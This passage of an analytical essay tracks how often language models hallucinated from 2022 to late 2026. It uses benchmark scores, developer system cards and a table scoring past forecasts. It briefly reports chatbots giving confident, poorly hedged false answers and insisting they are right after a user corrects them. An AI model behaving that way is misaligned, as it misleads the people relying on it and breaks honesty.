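Size helped less than one might expect. Larger models generally had more factual knowledge, but Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a higher net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less. These results would have discouraged a developer who had planned to eliminate hallucination by making models larger.

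Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the best score to 13. The Decoder attributed this mainly to accuracy, since the model still gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not get right. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reduced that rate to 50%, while accuracy barely changed, from 56% to 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 39% of all questions to about 22%. Google had evidently found a way to make the model abstain mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

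OpenAI made a similar change later. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Before that, the rate had risen from 86% for GPT-5.5.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. By the start of November, the best net score on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, more than four times as many as Carbon.

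Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in that list, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it cannot have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. Its developers seem to have accepted many abstentions in exchange for very few errors.

The best net score therefore rose from about 5 to 54 within a year, even though the questions had become harder. Artificial Analysis had made AA-Omniscience part of its Intelligence Index, which developers like to lead, so a prominent ranking now penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had called for this sort of reform, and hallucination rates then fell at several companies. The timing fits their argument, but developers had other reasons to reduce errors, and these figures don't show how much each reason contributed.

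### What developers report about their newest models

Developers' own measurements also show improvement, but they are hard to compare with the outside ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether Astra made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially when it had little time to reason.

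OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. Because the test includes only conversations that an older model got wrong, a new model that was just as error-prone, but made its errors in different conversations, would still appear to have improved. How much this favours Astra depends on how many of the conversations came from Sol and how many from models older than both.

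Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several figures in its launch announcement for Astra after publication. The announcement gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, but for a short time it gave 2% and 9.4%. At 4.2% and 12.2%, Astra hallucinated about a third as often as Sol; at 2% and 9.4%, it hallucinated about a fifth as often. Both Astra rates are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for the same model, which shows how much a hallucination rate depends on the questions and the denominator.

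Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, include abstentions. On a multilingual test of factual knowledge, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time, answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time, and was right on the remaining third or so, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card. By Artificial Analysis's method, its hallucination rate would be about 18%.

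These tests are also weak evidence of accuracy in some everyday uses. According to Voronoi, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it evaluated. Misrepresentation is broader than hallucination, so this is not a hallucination rate. But the finding makes it unwise to infer from a rate of 1% or 4% on a developer's test that a chatbot will be that accurate about this morning's news.

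### From a rate to a number of errors

A falling hallucination rate need not mean fewer false answers if more people use the models. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to Prakash (2023), and 800 million users by late 2025, according to TheDayAfterAI News.

The number of false answers can rise even as the error rate falls. Suppose 100 million people each ask a chatbot ten factual questions a month and 10% of the answers are false. They receive 100 million false answers a month. If 800 million people each still ask ten questions but the error rate falls to 2.5%, the total doubles to 200 million. The real figures are unknown, and people who find a chatbot more reliable will probably ask it more.

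The number of false answers depended on adoption at least as much as on the model. Researchers who had thought hard about untruthful AI, such as Evans and colleagues in 2021, expected it to spread over years and decades. Nobody could have calculated the total from the training objective, and a forecaster who predicted the error rate exactly could still have been wrong about the total by a factor of a hundred.

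### When readers believe fluent text

A false answer does most of its harm when someone believes and acts on it, and chatbots give readers few warnings. CleanTechnica's *AI Keeps Claiming To Know Stuff It Doesn’t* (2026) criticizes AI answers for sounding official and being poorly hedged, and chatbots for sometimes insisting they are right after a user corrects them. This is one writer's opinion, but it is consistent with evidence that human raters and reward models rate confident answers more highly.

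There is good evidence that people accept fabricated material, including people whose job is to check it. Lawyers have filed invented cases, and most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced in biology preprints remained after journal publication. But these cases don't isolate the effect of fluency. A lawyer short of time might have copied a clumsily written citation too, and reviewers seldom look up references, however well written. To measure that effect, an experimenter would have to give people the same false claims in polished and awkward prose and compare how often they believed each version.

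The older translation systems at least suggest why fluency should matter. Readers could see when a statistical translation was garbled and look for another one, but to notice a fluent mistranslation they had to know the source language, which people who rely on translations usually don't.

Harm may also fall more slowly than the error rate, as Weidinger and colleagues feared in 2021, because people stop checking a source that is usually right. If 10% of a chatbot's answers are false and users catch half of them, they accept a false answer 5% of the time. If a later model is wrong only 2% of the time, but its users check less and catch only a tenth of the errors, they accept a false answer 1.8% of the time. Errors have fallen by 80%, but accepted errors have fallen by only 64%. Users in this example are still better off, and would be worse off only if they also began to trust the model with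 much more serious decisions, which is quite possible in medicine or law.

### Who was surprised

The table compares the forecasts with what happened by late 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, 2023 | Human feedback will reduce and eventually eliminate hallucination | None | Large reductions, no elimination |
| LeCun, 2023 | Models of this type cannot be made reliable | None | Much more reliable on several tests, but still fallible |
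| Altman, June 2023 | A much better place, and no more talk of the problem | December 2024 to June 2025 | Rates rose on PersonQA in April 2025, and OpenAI was still publishing research on the problem in 2026 |
| Bender, 2023 | Not fixable | None | Depends on what counts as fixed |
| Habib, April 2024 | Solvable within a year | April 2025 | Not solved by then |
| Suleyman | Much more accurate AI | 2025 | Too vague to score |

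The forecasts with deadlines were too optimistic. Altman may have been right about the direction, since Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. But people were still talking about the problem in June 2025, and the sharpest improvement on AA-Omniscience came in the following year.

Persistence did not surprise the whole field. Bender and LeCun expected it, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT listed three reasons why the problem would be hard to fix. When Altman made his forecast six months later, he did not explain how OpenAI would overcome those difficulties. He was speaking publicly as the head of a company that sold the product, so he may have been more hopeful than he would have been with his engineers. Journalists are also more likely to print a bold promise than a researcher's admission of not knowing.

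Still, the optimists had technical reasons for their view, not just commercial ones. Sutskever had seen more unreleased models than almost anyone, and he had a specific mechanism in mind. His mistake, if he made one, was to treat human feedback as a steady source of information about what is true, when raters often reward whatever sounds right. OpenAI's puzzled response to o3 suggests that even in 2025 people inside the leading companies could not reliably predict whether the next model would hallucinate more or less. The persistence of hallucination therefore surprised mainly optimists, but they included some of the best-informed people in the field.

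The falling rates are a bigger problem for the pessimists than is usually acknowledged. LeCun's argument implied that a long answer would almost certainly go wrong, but reasoning models now write thousands of tokens before giving correct answers. Carbon's 5% rate of wrong answers on deliberately difficult questions is also hard to reconcile with the belief that such systems can't be made reliable, at least if a reliable system is allowed to abstain. If it must answer almost any question correctly, Carbon is still unreliable, because it failed to answer about four in ten.

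Bender's claim is harder to judge because it depends on what "fixable" means. If it means that a model never states a falsehood, she has been right so far, and few researchers would disagree. If it means that the problem can become small enough to ignore for most purposes, her remark does not show that this is impossible. Suzuki, a mathematician at the University of Hong Kong, drew this distinction in a 2025 talk, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suzuki accepts the proofs that every model must fail on some inputs, but argues that they do not explain the failures people meet in practice, since such inputs may be very rare.

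The record since 2022 fits the following forecast better than any in the table: models would hallucinate less as they learned more facts and as developers penalised wrong answers, but the rate would rise whenever a new training method rewarded attempts more than caution. Someone who understood both pretraining and the usual scoring rules could have made this forecast in 2023. To put a year on it, they would have needed to know when developers would decide that a wrong answer was worse for them than an abstention.
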